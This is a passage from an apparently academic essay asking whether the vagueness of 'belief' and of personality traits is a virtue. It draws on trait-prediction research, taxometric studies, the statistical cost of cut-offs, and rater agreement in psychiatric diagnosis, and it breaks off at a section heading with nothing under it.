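One of his examples is "fish". The word once covered whales, but zoologists found they could say much more about a narrower group that excluded whales. Another is "warm", which became more exact in stages. People could first say which of two things was warmer, and then use a thermometer to give each a temperature. The laws of physics relate temperature to pressure and volume, which would not be possible with "warm" and "cold" alone.

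Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski describe Schwitzgebel's theory as a "theoretical explication" of the everyday concept of belief. Schwitzgebel himself uses the word "rigorize" in his 2026 paper and does not mention Carnap there. He thinks everyday talk about belief has conflicting strands, because people sometimes treat beliefs as hidden causes and sometimes as patterns in what a person does and feels. We can make the concept more rigorous by emphasizing one strand, and he thinks practical considerations should decide which.

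Schwitzgebel can consistently make the concept of belief more rigorous and call its imprecision a feature, because a concept can become more exact in one respect and stay vague in another. On his account, inner architecture matters to belief only through the dispositions it supports, but he leaves open how many of those dispositions are enough. By Carnap's standards, this is an incomplete explication. To defend stopping there, Schwitzgebel has to show that an exact threshold would make the concept less fruitful or too different from the one people use.

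In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), another blog post, he allows that scientists might construct the stereotype for a belief instead of taking it from everyday psychology. They could then choose a short list of dispositions, give each a weight and set a minimum score. Someone who followed Carnap's treatment of "warm" might instead begin with comparisons, such as whether Juliet is closer to believing in racial equality than one of her colleagues is. This would work only if one of them had more of every relevant disposition, because otherwise somebody would have to weigh the dispositions against one another.

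Credence is already an exact replacement for part of the concept of belief. It has clear mathematical rules and has been very fruitful in statistics and decision theory, but it describes Geraldine and Juliet badly. P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap more generally that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject. His objection doesn't count against statisticians using credence, but a student who wants to know whether Juliet will grade her fairly needs an answer to the original question.

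### Imprecise concepts in psychology and biology

Some psychologists think their field does too little explication. In *Back to Basics* (2022), Laura Bringmann, Timon Elmer and Markus Eronen argue that unclear concepts affect all aspects of psychological research, from everyday terms to statistical measures, and recommend that researchers clarify their concepts repeatedly as the work goes on. The problem could arise for belief if one laboratory counted people as believing in racial equality when they ticked "agree", and another when they graded essays fairly. Juliet would be a believer in the first laboratory and a non-believer in the second, and the two might publish conflicting results about "belief" without disagreeing about any fact.

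In biology, however, imprecise concepts have often been productive. Biologists used to think of a gene as a stretch of DNA with the instructions for a single protein. Later they found that cells can cut up and rejoin the copies of one stretch in different ways. The fruit fly gene *Dscam1* could in principle produce 38,016 forms of its protein this way. Other genes overlap or lie inside one another. Genetics has progressed rapidly even though biologists have no agreed definition that settles where every gene starts and stops.

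In 1994 the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters argued that in molecular biology a gene is always a gene *for* a particular sequence in some product, at some stage while the cell is making it. A biologist who specifies the product and the stage can usually say exactly which DNA she means. The word "gene" on its own leaves these details open, so researchers with different interests can share it.

Celso Neto (2020), in *When Imprecision Is a Good Thing*, makes a related argument about "lineage", roughly a line of ancestors and descendants. The concept does not specify whether the things in the line are cells, organisms or species. Neto argues that this helps biologists carry principles and methods from one area to another. He also thinks different types of imprecision help in different ways, so a defense of one imprecise concept may not apply to another.

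These examples support the use of imprecise concepts, but they give less support to the use of concepts with borderline cases. "Lineage" is useful largely because it is broad, and "gene" because it lets each user fill in the details. A critic of vagueness could accept both advantages and still want every detail to be exact once someone has filled it in.

"Believes" works partly like "gene". We can say that Juliet believes in racial equality as far as debates are concerned, just as a biologist can say which product a gene is for. But while the biologist can usually use the product to identify a definite stretch of DNA, naming a purpose doesn't settle how fairly Juliet must grade before a student should count her as a believer. Psychologists can avoid the confusion between the two laboratories without agreeing on a cut-off, if each laboratory reports which dispositions it measured. A cut-off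 would need a further justification, such as better predictions of what people will do.

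## Personality traits: what prediction gains or loses from a sharp cut-off

Psychologists have tried for a century to predict people's behavior from their personality traits, so traits are a good place to look for evidence that a cut-off improves prediction. Schwitzgebel's defense of vague belief also relies on comparing belief to traits, and the comparison would not help him much if we could predict little about people's behavior from words like "hot-tempered".

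### Mischel's challenge

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that traits predict behavior poorly. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, quotes the best-known passage, where Mischel coins "personality coefficient" for a correlation between 0.20 and 0.30. He said researchers kept finding correlations of this size when they compared a trait score from a questionnaire with almost anything measured in another way. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.30 leaves 91% of the variation in behavior unexplained. Richard Nisbett later raised the upper limit to 0.40, which still leaves 84% unexplained.

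Many researchers had assumed that people would rank in much the same order on a trait from one situation to the next. If Ann loses her temper more than Ben at work, she should also lose it more at home. Studies of schoolchildren in the 1920s had already found little support for this assumption. In 2004, Mischel wrote that researchers had been looking for the coherence of personality in the wrong places.

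Funder thinks correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 are respectable. They are about as large as the effects of situations in some of social psychology's most famous experiments. By one common conversion, they allow 65% to 70% of yes-or-no predictions to be right, compared with 50% for guessing. He adds that when a behavior has many causes, no single cause can correlate with it much more strongly than this. That is a fair defense of studying traits, but a housemate who hears that Ann is hot-tempered still learns little about whether she will shout tonight.

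### Averaging over many acts

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that a single act was the wrong thing to predict. Whether Ann shouts on Tuesday depends on her temper, but also on her sleep, the traffic and who else is in the room. Over many days these other influences tend to cancel out, while her temper affects her behaviour every time.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists also use to decide how long a test should be, shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that any two acts correlate at r across people. A share r of the variation in each act then comes from something the acts have in common, and the remaining 1 − r is peculiar to that act. Averaging n acts leaves the common part alone and divides the peculiar part by n. The reliability of the average, meaning its expected correlation with the average of n other acts of the same kind, is:

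reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If single acts correlate with each other at 0.15, the average of five acts has a reliability of about 0.47, the average of 20 about 0.78, and the average of 100 about 0.95.

On the same assumptions, even a perfect measure of Ann's tendency would correlate with one of her acts at only √0.15, or about 0.39, which is almost exactly Nisbett's upper limit. Mischel's low figures and Epstein's high ones are therefore compatible. Someone who calls Ann hot-tempered can predict her behaviour well over a year but poorly on a given day.

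An average may also be stable for a reason that has little to do with the person. If Ann serves the same rude customers every week, they may keep her average at work the same. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, distinguish stability over time from consistency across situations, and point out that researchers can average within each situation before comparing situations. Even if Ann's average at work is highly stable from month to month, it may not predict her average at home.

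One response is to describe people situation by situation, as Schwitzgebel recommends for people who are neither clearly extraverted nor clearly introverted. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda developed this idea into "if ... then" profiles, such as "unsociable if at work, sociable if at home". Funder reports that in a 2008 study by Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff, stability was about 0.80 for people's general levels of behavior but only about 0.30 for their individual patterns across situations.

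He also warns that narrower descriptions predict less. Mary is dominant at work but not at home, except when she and her husband discuss money, and we could keep adding such qualifications with no obvious place to stop. If we say only that she tends to be dominant in business meetings, we will predict her behavior in meetings well and nothing else. A broad word such as "extraverted" is riskier because it implies that someone with many friends will also like loud music. That prediction may be wrong, but it goes beyond what we already know. This favors general words over narrow ones, whether or not their boundaries are vague.

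### Typical acts and fuzzy membership

Several psychologists built imprecise boundaries into their accounts of traits. Eleanor Rosch had found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. In the late 1970s, Nancy Cantor and Mischel applied this idea to traits. In one experiment, people read a description of an extraverted character and later tended to "remember" other words typical of extraverts that weren't in it. They seemed to fill in the gaps by comparing the character with a prototype, a mental picture of a typical extravert. The experiment shows how people think about traits, but the prototype could still predict extraverts' behavior poorly.

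Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, turned the idea into a way of measuring traits. On their account, "Mary is arrogant" means that she has performed many arrogant acts over some period, compared with a norm. To find such acts for each trait, they asked students to think of, for example, the most dominant people they knew and to write down things those people had done that showed their dominance. They drew up a list of 100 acts for each of six traits, with some help from experts for "aloof". Panels of judges then rated each act from 1 to 7 for how good an example of the trait it was. In the instructions, Buss and Craik compared this to judging colors, where an orangish red is still red but is not the best example of it.

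Forbidding someone to leave the room was a central example of dominance, and walking ahead of everyone else was a marginal one. Insisting on doing the driving was a marginal example of being quarrelsome, and it could as easily count as dominant. Buss and Craik expect this overlap because they think the categories blend at the edges.

Individual judges agreed only weakly. The average correlation between two judges' ratings ranged from 0.12 for "agreeable" to 0.44 for "quarrelsome". But the panels' average ratings had reliabilities of at least 0.95 for every trait except "agreeable", which had 0.77. The Spearman–Brown formula applies to judges as well as acts, so an average correlation of 0.20 among the 79 judges of "dominant" gives a reliability of 0.95. A large enough panel can therefore rank acts consistently without a sharp cut-off for the trait, though a single judge's ranking is much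 less reliable.

Buss and Craik also asked 100 students which of the acts they had performed, which allows a check on Epstein's arithmetic:

| Trait | Average correlation between two acts | Reliability predicted for 100 acts | Reliability found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloof | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Submissive | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Agreeable | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Dominant | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

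The correlations between acts were even lower than 0.15, but the totals were still reliable. However, the students reported on themselves from memory, and some may have been more inclined than others to say yes to anything. Buss and Craik acknowledge that this could have inflated their figures. Students who reported many dominant acts did not report fewer submissive ones, although one would expect them to if the two traits were opposites.

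Buss and Craik count what a person has done, whereas Schwitzgebel considers what she would do, so on their count a hermit who meets nobody scores zero for dominance. They also make no allowance for excuses, so a man who takes an insult calmly at gunpoint counts as calm on that occasion. If excuses are rare, they will cause little error in a long record.

### How much people vary from hour to hour

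Fleeson (2001) reports three studies in which people repeatedly described their own behavior over two to three weeks of everyday life. In studies of this type, participants carry a device and rate themselves several times a day, for example from 1 to 7, on the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. Each person's ratings on a trait form a distribution with a center and a spread. Fleeson proposed defining the trait as this whole distribution, which he called a density distribution.

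The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait, so a quiet person had lively hours. Yet the center of each person's spread was almost perfectly stable, and the width of the spread was a stable characteristic too. In extraversion, the width reflected how strongly someone reacted to features of the situation.

*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that only 18% to 33% of the variation in momentary Big Five ratings lies between people, with the rest within each person. A person's average can still be very stable. If a quarter of the variation lies between people and each person gives five ratings a day, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a week's average a reliability of about 0.92. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, people's average feelings of neuroticism, extraversion and openness in one week correlated at 0.93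 to 0.96 with their averages in the next. The spread of each person's ratings was less stable, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.82.

Consecutive weeks are an easy test of stability because little in a person's life changes between them. In two studies of emotions, Shryock, Condon and Weston found that an average of 14 observations per person was enough to reach a stability of 0.50 over a year, a level they call modest.

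In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, Fleeson concludes that Mischel's side was right about momentary behavior and the defenders of traits were right about long-run trends. His approach also gives an exact description of people whom Schwitzgebel calls in-between extraverts. Someone who is mildly sociable every day and someone who loves parties on some days and dreads them on others may both average 4 out of 7, but the second person's scores vary much more. Neither description requires deciding whether the person is extraverted.

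### Whether nature supplies a boundary

A cut-off would be easier to justify if people fell into natural groups. Biologists do not have to choose a boundary between cats and dogs, because there are no animals in between. Psychologists call such a natural group a taxon, and Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometric analysis to look for them. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* distinguishes taxa, which have distinct boundaries, from everything else, which needs a conventional threshold.

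In one taxometric procedure, a researcher has two measures of temper for a large group of people. She lines the people up by their scores on the first measure and moves a cut along the line. At each point she compares the average score on the second measure for people above the cut with the average for people below it. If there are two types of people, the difference is greatest near the boundary between them, and a graph of the differences has a hump. If temper varies continuously, the graph is shaped like a dish. For two normally distributed measures that correlate at 0.5, the difference is 0.80 standard deviations when the cut is at the median and 0.97 when it separates the top tenth from the rest.

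Researchers used to judge these graphs by eye. Since 2007, most researchers have compared each graph with graphs from two sets of simulated data, one with a taxon and one without. The comparison yields an index from 0 to 1. Values above 0.55 favor a taxon, values below 0.45 favor a continuous dimension, and values in between are ambiguous.

Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, combined 317 findings that used this index. About five times as many findings favored a dimension as favored a taxon, and the overall estimate was 0.40. Normal personality was clearly dimensional, and personality disorders even more so. Among findings that did not use the index, 58% favored a taxon, compared with 17% of those that did. Haslam and colleagues therefore suspect that many of the older discoveries of taxa were spurious.

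They found six psychological candidates for a taxon, including autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder, but most had only a single independent replication. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, have since weakened the case that autism is a taxon. Many studies that found a taxon had recruited diagnosed and undiagnosed people separately and then merged the two samples. This leaves out many people in the middle, which can create an artificial gap between the groups. In simulations, such merging consistently produced false categories from continuous data.

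Taxometric research is less informative about belief, since none of the 17 domains in Haslam and colleagues' review covers ordinary factual beliefs. The closest is a mixed domain that includes racist attitudes, interest in science and religious fundamentalism, where the findings were dimensional overall. Religious fundamentalism looked like a taxon in samples of young people from Egypt and Saudi Arabia, but both samples came from one article and no other research group has confirmed the result.

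A word can be precise even if it marks no natural boundary. Speed varies continuously, but a speed limit is exact. Even if personality did divide into natural types, or taxa, some people could still be borderline cases, because two types can overlap on every available measure. The findings remove one argument for a cut-off, that it would mark a division already present in personality. Anyone who wants to say exactly where "hot-tempered" starts has to defend the line by its usefulness.

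### What a cut-off costs

A cut-off treats everyone on the same side alike. If it lies at the median, someone just above the middle counts as equal to the angriest person in the country and as different from someone just below the middle. For a normally distributed trait, we can calculate how much this weakens prediction. If a share p of people lie above the cut-off, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point, then splitting people into two groups multiplies the trait's correlation with anything it predicts in a straight line by:

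φ / √(p(1 − p))

At the median this is 0.399/0.5, or about 0.80. For the top tenth it is 0.1755/0.3, or about 0.59. A correlation of 0.30 shrinks as follows:

| Share above the cut-off | Multiplier | 0.30 becomes | People needed to match a study of 100 with graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.80 | 0.24 | about 157 |
| A quarter | 0.73 | 0.22 | about 186 |
| A tenth | 0.59 | 0.18 | about 292 |
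| A hundredth | 0.27 | 0.08 | about 1,390 |

A sharp cut-off loses more predictive power the closer it is to either extreme, because almost everyone then falls into one large group and the measure ignores all the differences among them. This is a problem for words like "hot-tempered", which people tend to reserve for unusual cases.

We lose more predictive accuracy if we split the behavior as well as the trait. Suppose graded scores for temper and for complaints from customers correlate at 0.30. When we cut both at the median, the correlation falls to about 0.19, and we can use temper to place people in the correct half for complaints about 60% of the time. The higher figure of 65% would be right only if the correlation were still 0.30 after the cuts.

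A sharp line also exaggerates small errors of measurement. The average of 20 acts had a reliability of 0.78. If we divide people at the median of one such average and then repeat this with 20 different acts, between a fifth and a quarter of the people will change sides, even though nobody's temper has changed. Most of them will be near the line, and their scores will have moved only a little.

Real data match these calculations. Markon, Chmielewski and Miller (2011), in *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology*, combined 58 studies with 59,575 participants and estimated that a continuous measure of mental disorder is 15% more reliable and 37% more valid than a discrete one, where validity is how well a measure correlates with the other things it should correlate with. We would expect a 37% gain in validity from undoing a split that separated the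 top quarter from the rest. With that gain, researchers would need little more than half as many participants for the same statistical power. The review covers mental disorders rather than everyday traits, but Haslam and colleagues find both to be mostly dimensional, so there is no obvious reason why a cut-off should work better for traits.

A cut-off can still be useful when someone must choose between two options. Toffalini and colleagues accept that a diagnosis may be needed for access to services even if the underlying condition is continuous. But the score can stay graded until the decision is made. An employer can weigh a graded score for temper with everything else about an applicant before deciding whom to hire. Another employer can set a different cut-off without retesting anyone.

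### Exact scores and vague words

These results are bad for sharp categories, but they don't support vague ones. The categories did worse than graded scores, which are not vague. "Ann scored 82 out of 100" has no cut-off and no borderline cases. Markon and colleagues did not compare either the categories or the scores with a vague description such as "Ann is hot-tempered."

A simple model gives a rough idea of how well the plain remark would predict. Suppose speakers can say only "hot-tempered" or "not hot-tempered", and the line each speaker uses varies around the median with a standard deviation half that of the trait. The multiplier is then about 0.71, which is worse than the 0.80 for a fixed line. A fixed line also did better in Lipman's example of "tall".

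Speakers can use more than two grades, though, by saying that someone is not at all, slightly, fairly, very or extremely hot-tempered. If these five grades are equally common and have exact boundaries, the multiplier rises to 0.94. If the boundaries vary as before, it is about 0.84, so people still convey more with five vague grades than with one exact line. The improvement comes from having more grades. Exact boundaries would increase it, but speakers haven't agreed on any. A vague word that people can easily qualify may therefore be more useful than a sharp yes-or-no category, though less useful than a score.

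The scores also depend on vague words. Participants in a study like Fleeson's rate how well "energetic" describes their last half hour, and one person's 4 may be another's 5. Buss and Craik's list of dominant acts came from students' untrained sense of what dominance is. Once researchers have fixed the list and the weights, a score is exact, but they could reasonably have chosen a different list or different weights. Averaging reduces random error in such a score, but it does not show which weights are right.

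This evidence supports Schwitzgebel's idea that people match a stereotype by degrees, since describing people by degree predicts better than dividing them into two groups. The studies did not test his further claim that an open boundary is useful.

### Scoring beliefs in the same way

Psychologists already do something similar for some convictions. In 1974, Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen asked students about 100 religious activities. The students' attitudes toward religion predicted single activities weakly but the total much better, as Epstein later found for traits. Researchers could do the same for Juliet, the professor with divided attitudes to race, by recording what she says in debates, how she grades and who surprises her, and comparing her total with her colleagues'.

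A total score would hide the gap between Juliet's arguments and her automatic reactions, which is the most interesting thing about her. If she scores 10 out of 10 for her arguments and 2 out of 10 for her reactions, she averages 6, the same as a colleague who is lukewarm in both respects. Fleeson's spread would distinguish her from the colleague, but it would not show which of her dispositions were egalitarian. A student choosing a class would do better with two separate scores, and could ignore the one for her arguments.

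Other beliefs fit the method less well. Joe's belief that there is beer in his fridge may last only until the evening, which is too short for anyone to observe 20 relevant acts. As Moore and Botterill stress, what people do with a belief also depends heavily on their desires, so two acts that express the same belief may correlate only weakly across people. If the correlation were only 0.02, then by the Spearman–Brown formula it would take about 174 acts to reach the reliability that 20 acts give at 0.15. Researchers could more quickly ask Joe what he believes. They could also reduce the number of acts needed by measuring his desires, or by offering everyone a reward for finding a beer, so that the differences between people came mostly from what they believed.

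Simple factual beliefs should also look less continuous than traits, because someone who has just put beer in the fridge will have nearly all the dispositions that go with believing it is there, and someone who has just taken out the last bottle will have almost none. If most people match the stereotype by either 95% or 5%, any cut-off from 20% to 80% will sort them identically and lose little predictive accuracy. The choice of cut-off matters only for in-between cases like Juliet and Geraldine.

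## How far trained judges agree when a concept has no exact criterion

Schwitzgebel says that fuzzy concepts such as belief and extraversion "require expertise to apply". If he is right, people with that expertise should often reach the same verdict about the same person, and their verdicts should be better than other people's. Psychiatrists have been testing something close to this for more than sixty years. Their diagnoses, like dispositional stereotypes, are clusters of features that few people match completely. Since 1980 the American manual of diagnoses has also contained explicit rules, often including how many features a person must have to receive a diagnosis.

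Schwitzgebel says that when a person's dispositions are mixed, people's intuitions about what she believes diverge, or they treat her as an in-between case. This exception makes his claim about agreement harder to test, because one could explain away any disagreement by calling the case mixed. A fair test needs a way to identify mixed cases that doesn't depend on the judges' verdicts.

### Agreement beyond chance

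Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients and decide whether each one has a certain disorder:

| | Clinician B: yes | Clinician B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Clinician A: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree about 85 patients, a rate of 0.85. But they would sometimes agree even if they diagnosed at random. Clinician A says yes to 30% of patients and clinician B to 25%, so by chance they would both say yes to 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of them and both say no to 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, compares the clinicians' improvement on chance with the largest improvement possible:

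kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 0 means that judges agree no more than chance would predict, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agree.

Kappa also depends on how common the disorder is. Suppose both clinicians say yes to only 3 patients and no to 82, while A alone says yes to 8 and B alone to 7. They still agree on 85 patients, but chance agreement is now 0.81 and kappa falls to 0.20. *Decision-Making Models and Interrater Agreement* warns that, for this reason, kappas from different studies may not be comparable.

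### Psychiatry before and after explicit criteria

The first two editions of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) gave only a brief description of each disorder. According to *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders*, clinicians found these descriptions easy to use because they just judged how closely a patient's symptoms matched them. Schwitzgebel thinks people ascribe beliefs in much the same way.

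In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck and colleagues, 1962), pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients. They agreed on the specific diagnosis in 54% of cases. When both said they were certain, they agreed 81% of the time, so they had some sense of which cases were hard. They also rated the depth of each patient's depression on a four-point scale, and their ratings differed by at most one point for 99% of patients.

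The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two ratings on such a short scale are likely to be close even by chance. In an example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a health visitor and a general practitioner each rated the health of 366 people as poor, fair, good or excellent. Their ratings were within one level of each other for 92% of the people, but chance alone would have produced 83%. Kappa for exact agreement was only 0.13.

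Psychiatrists in different countries also disagreed. Around 1970, a joint project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones. The third edition of the manual, DSM-III (1980), replaced the brief descriptions with explicit criteria, typically a list of symptoms and the number a patient must have. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, the DSM-III task force concentrated on getting clinicians to agree and hoped that evidence for the validity of the diagnoses would follow.

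Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, list kappas from before and after the reform, including these:

| | 1974 review | DSM-III field trials | DSM-5 field trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mood disorders | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.56 (bipolar I), 0.28 (major depression) |
| Anxiety disorders | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 (generalized anxiety disorder) |

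Differences between the trials exaggerate both the sharp rise in agreement that explicit criteria seem to have produced in 1980 and the apparent disappearance of that gain by 2013. The DSM-III trials grouped the mood disorders together, which makes agreement easier, and both clinicians rated the same interview for a third of the patients.

The DSM-5 trials were a harder test. At 11 academic centers, two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, using their normal style, and then filled in a computerized checklist of criteria (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013, *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*). Unlike many earlier trials, these did not exclude patients who had several disorders or an unclear set of symptoms.

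For major depression in adults, the kappa across all sites was 0.28, and site results ranged from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 at UCLA. Borderline personality disorder is a pattern of unstable moods and relationships (the name does not refer to borderline cases in the philosophical sense). Its kappa was 0.54, which combines 0.75 in Toronto with 0.34 in Houston. The disorder was rarer in Toronto, which would tend to lower kappa there. Something other than the written criteria must explain why clinicians in Toronto agreed so much better.

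Regier and colleagues call kappas from 0.40 to 0.59 "good", and by this standard 14 of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients were good or better. In 1974 Robert Spitzer, who later led the work on DSM-III, and Joseph Fleiss called only values above 0.7 satisfactory. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results came out, objected to lowering the standard and mentioned a study of children's skin lesions whose authors considered values of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor".

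Other studies have found better agreement. *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025) combined 93 studies of adults and estimated kappas between 0.60 and 0.73 for the main groups of disorders, including 0.65 for personality disorders. The results varied greatly between studies, so these averages are a poor guide to what any one clinic would find. Post-traumatic stress disorder had the lowest kappa in this review but was among the most reliable diagnoses in the DSM-5 trials.

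### Why clinicians with the same checklist disagree

One reason clinicians disagree is that they do not always get the same information. A patient may mention something in the second interview that she left out of the first, or may have changed in between. Standardized questions do not remove this problem. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, trained interviewers asked 60 people the same questions twice, on average nine days apart. Agreement between the two interviews, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.90 for PTSD to 0.30 for social anxiety disorder.

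The cut-off causes more disagreement. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and one of the five must be low mood or a loss of interest. Suppose two clinicians each judge each symptom correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If a patient has exactly five symptoms, each clinician has about a 71% chance of counting at least five, ignoring the extra rule about low mood and interest, so they will agree about the diagnosis only about 59% of the time. If the patient has two symptoms, they will agree about 96% of the time. Clinicians using a checklist can therefore agree on most clear cases but still often disagree about patients near the cut-off, even though the cut-off is exact.

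The rule also covers very different people, since 227 combinations of symptoms satisfy it and two patients with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, attributes the low kappa partly to the range of people who meet the criteria, from gravely disabled patients to many who never seek treatment. It adds that patients rated their own depression fairly consistently on a graded scale, with correlations above 0.6 from one occasion to the next, although patients presumably match their own earlier ratings more easily than two clinicians match each other's.

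The diagnostic criteria also contain vague phrases, such as "nearly every day" for how often a symptom must occur and "clinically significant" for how much distress the patient must have. Two clinicians can agree that a diagnosis requires five symptoms and still disagree about whether sleeping badly four nights a week counts as one.

Clinicians can also disagree about whether one disorder accounts for the symptoms of another. Regier and colleagues describe how one clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression, an anxiety disorder and an alcohol problem in the same patient, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. The two would agree only on the PTSD diagnosis. Deciding whether PTSD accounts for a symptom takes the same sort of judgment as deciding whether a threat excuses someone's silence.

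Finally, clinicians may not rely on the criteria much. *Operational criteria application does not change clinicians' opinion on the diagnosis* reports that clinicians kept their original view after applying the criteria. If clinicians form an overall impression first and fill in the checklist to match, explicit criteria will not make them agree more often.

### Clear cases, mixed cases and experience

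Boberg and colleagues removed one source of disagreement by giving doctors identical written cases. They asked 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries to diagnose up to two of nine invented patients each, using a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. This comes to 0.48 on a measure similar to kappa.

Agreement varied widely around the average. For a typical case of bipolar disorder, 94% of doctors chose that diagnosis, and for a typical case of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), 92% did. But for a patient with symptoms of both OCD and schizophrenia, 41% diagnosed OCD and 37% diagnosed schizophrenia. Schwitzgebel would expect roughly this pattern from a fuzzy concept. The answers to the mixed cases fell into a few sensible groups, so the doctors were not guessing.

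However, the mixed cases were not absolute borderline cases. Boberg and colleagues wrote most of the cases and designed each to satisfy the criteria for a particular disorder in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's manual, which ranks schizophrenia above OCD. A doctor who followed its rules would therefore have had an answer. But the researchers did not tell the doctors to apply the criteria, and many doctors apparently gave more weight to whatever stood out. So widespread disagreement about a case does not prove that it has no right answer, at least under a system with rules for such conflicts.

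Experience made no clear difference. Agreement was 0.50 among psychiatrists and 0.45 among doctors still training in psychiatry, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Doctors with more than 15 years' experience agreed no better than beginners. This counts against the idea that people apply fuzzy concepts more consistently the longer they practice. But everyone in the study had medical training, so there was no comparison with the general public. Perhaps people learn all they can about applying these concepts in the first few years.

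### Agreement is not validity

Judges can also agree on a diagnosis that is not valid. A diagnosis is valid if the people it picks out have something important in common, such as a cause, a likely course or a response to treatment. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever, which doctors can measure reliably but which does not identify any one disease. Very poor agreement does rule out validity, because clinicians who apply a label almost at random cannot be picking out such a group.

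*Does method matter* compares two ways of diagnosing the same 55 patients, newly admitted to hospital with psychosis: a structured interview and a "best estimate" from several longer conversations. Agreement between the two methods was low, with a kappa of 0.21. If the longer assessment was more accurate, interviewers using the structured method could agree with one another perfectly and still be wrong about many patients.

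We could make people agree about belief just as easily by ruling that someone believes whatever she says she believes. Any two observers would then agree that Juliet, the professor with divided attitudes to race, believes in racial equality, but their agreement would not help her students predict their grades.

### Matching patients to a prototype

Nancy Cantor and colleagues argued in 1980 that clinicians think of diagnoses as prototypes, much as people think of traits. They found that clinicians diagnosed patients more accurately and confidently when the patients had more of the features typical of a diagnosis. If so, some disagreement among clinicians arises because the patients are atypical, and better training would not remove it.

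Drew Westen and Jonathan Shedler developed this idea into a method for diagnosing personality disorders. A clinician reads a description of a type of person and rates how well the patient matches it. *Empirically Derived Prototypes for Personality Disorder Diagnosis* (2012) instructs clinicians to "form an overall impression" and then choose a number from 1 (no match) to 5 (a prototypical case). A rating of 4 or 5 counts as a diagnosis, and 3 means that the patient has significant features of the disorder. Clinicians can therefore give a yes-or-no diagnosis when one is needed without following a rule about which features to count.

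Prototype diagnosis can produce good agreement. *Prototype Personality Diagnosis in Clinical Practice* (Westen, DeFife and colleagues, 2010) compared clinicians' ratings after an interview with those of independent judges who watched it on video. The ratings for a disorder typically correlated at 0.72. But both sets of ratings were based on the same interview, whereas in the DSM-5 trials the patient could give each clinician a different account. A correlation between graded ratings also can't be compared directly with a kappa for yes-or-no answers.

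In *A Prototype Approach to Personality Disorder Diagnosis*, 291 psychiatrists and psychologists each described one of their patients. Prototype ratings were about as good as DSM-IV diagnoses at predicting how well patients functioned and responded to treatment, and the clinicians found the prototype ratings easier to use. But the same clinicians supplied the information for both kinds of diagnosis, so their general impression of a patient may have affected both.

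Critics regard prototypes as a return to the problems that led to DSM-III. *Intra-rater Kappa Accuracy of Prototype and ICD-10 Operational Criteria-Based Diagnoses* replies that well-built prototypes are reliable. The new prototypes differ from the old descriptions because researchers based them on data about many patients and everyone uses the same scale. The method therefore supports judgment guided by a carefully written description more than it supports unaided intuition. Nobody has written down Schwitzgebel's stereotypes for particular beliefs in this way.

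### Judging people one knows well

Friends and relatives may be the best judges of ordinary traits, such as a hot temper. Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones (2010) combined 263 samples in which other people had rated the personalities of 44,178 individuals. Two people's ratings of the same person correlated at roughly 0.3 to 0.45, depending on the trait. An average of several people's ratings is more reliable than one person's. If the correlation is 0.4, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of four people's ratings a reliability of 0.73, and the average of ten a reliability of 0.87.

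Connelly and Ones also found that seeing a person often helped raters a little, but knowing the person intimately helped much more, especially in rating emotional stability, which is hard to observe from outside. Other people's ratings predicted job performance and academic achievement better than self-ratings did.

This suggests that expertise may depend more on knowing a particular person well than on professional training in the concept. A friend of Ann's has seen her in many situations and knows which of her calm days have an excuse. A psychiatrist who has spent an hour with her knows more about tempers in general but has to guess at most of this. Schwitzgebel's claim is more plausible if expertise includes the friend's kind of knowledge.

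### Simple formulas against experts

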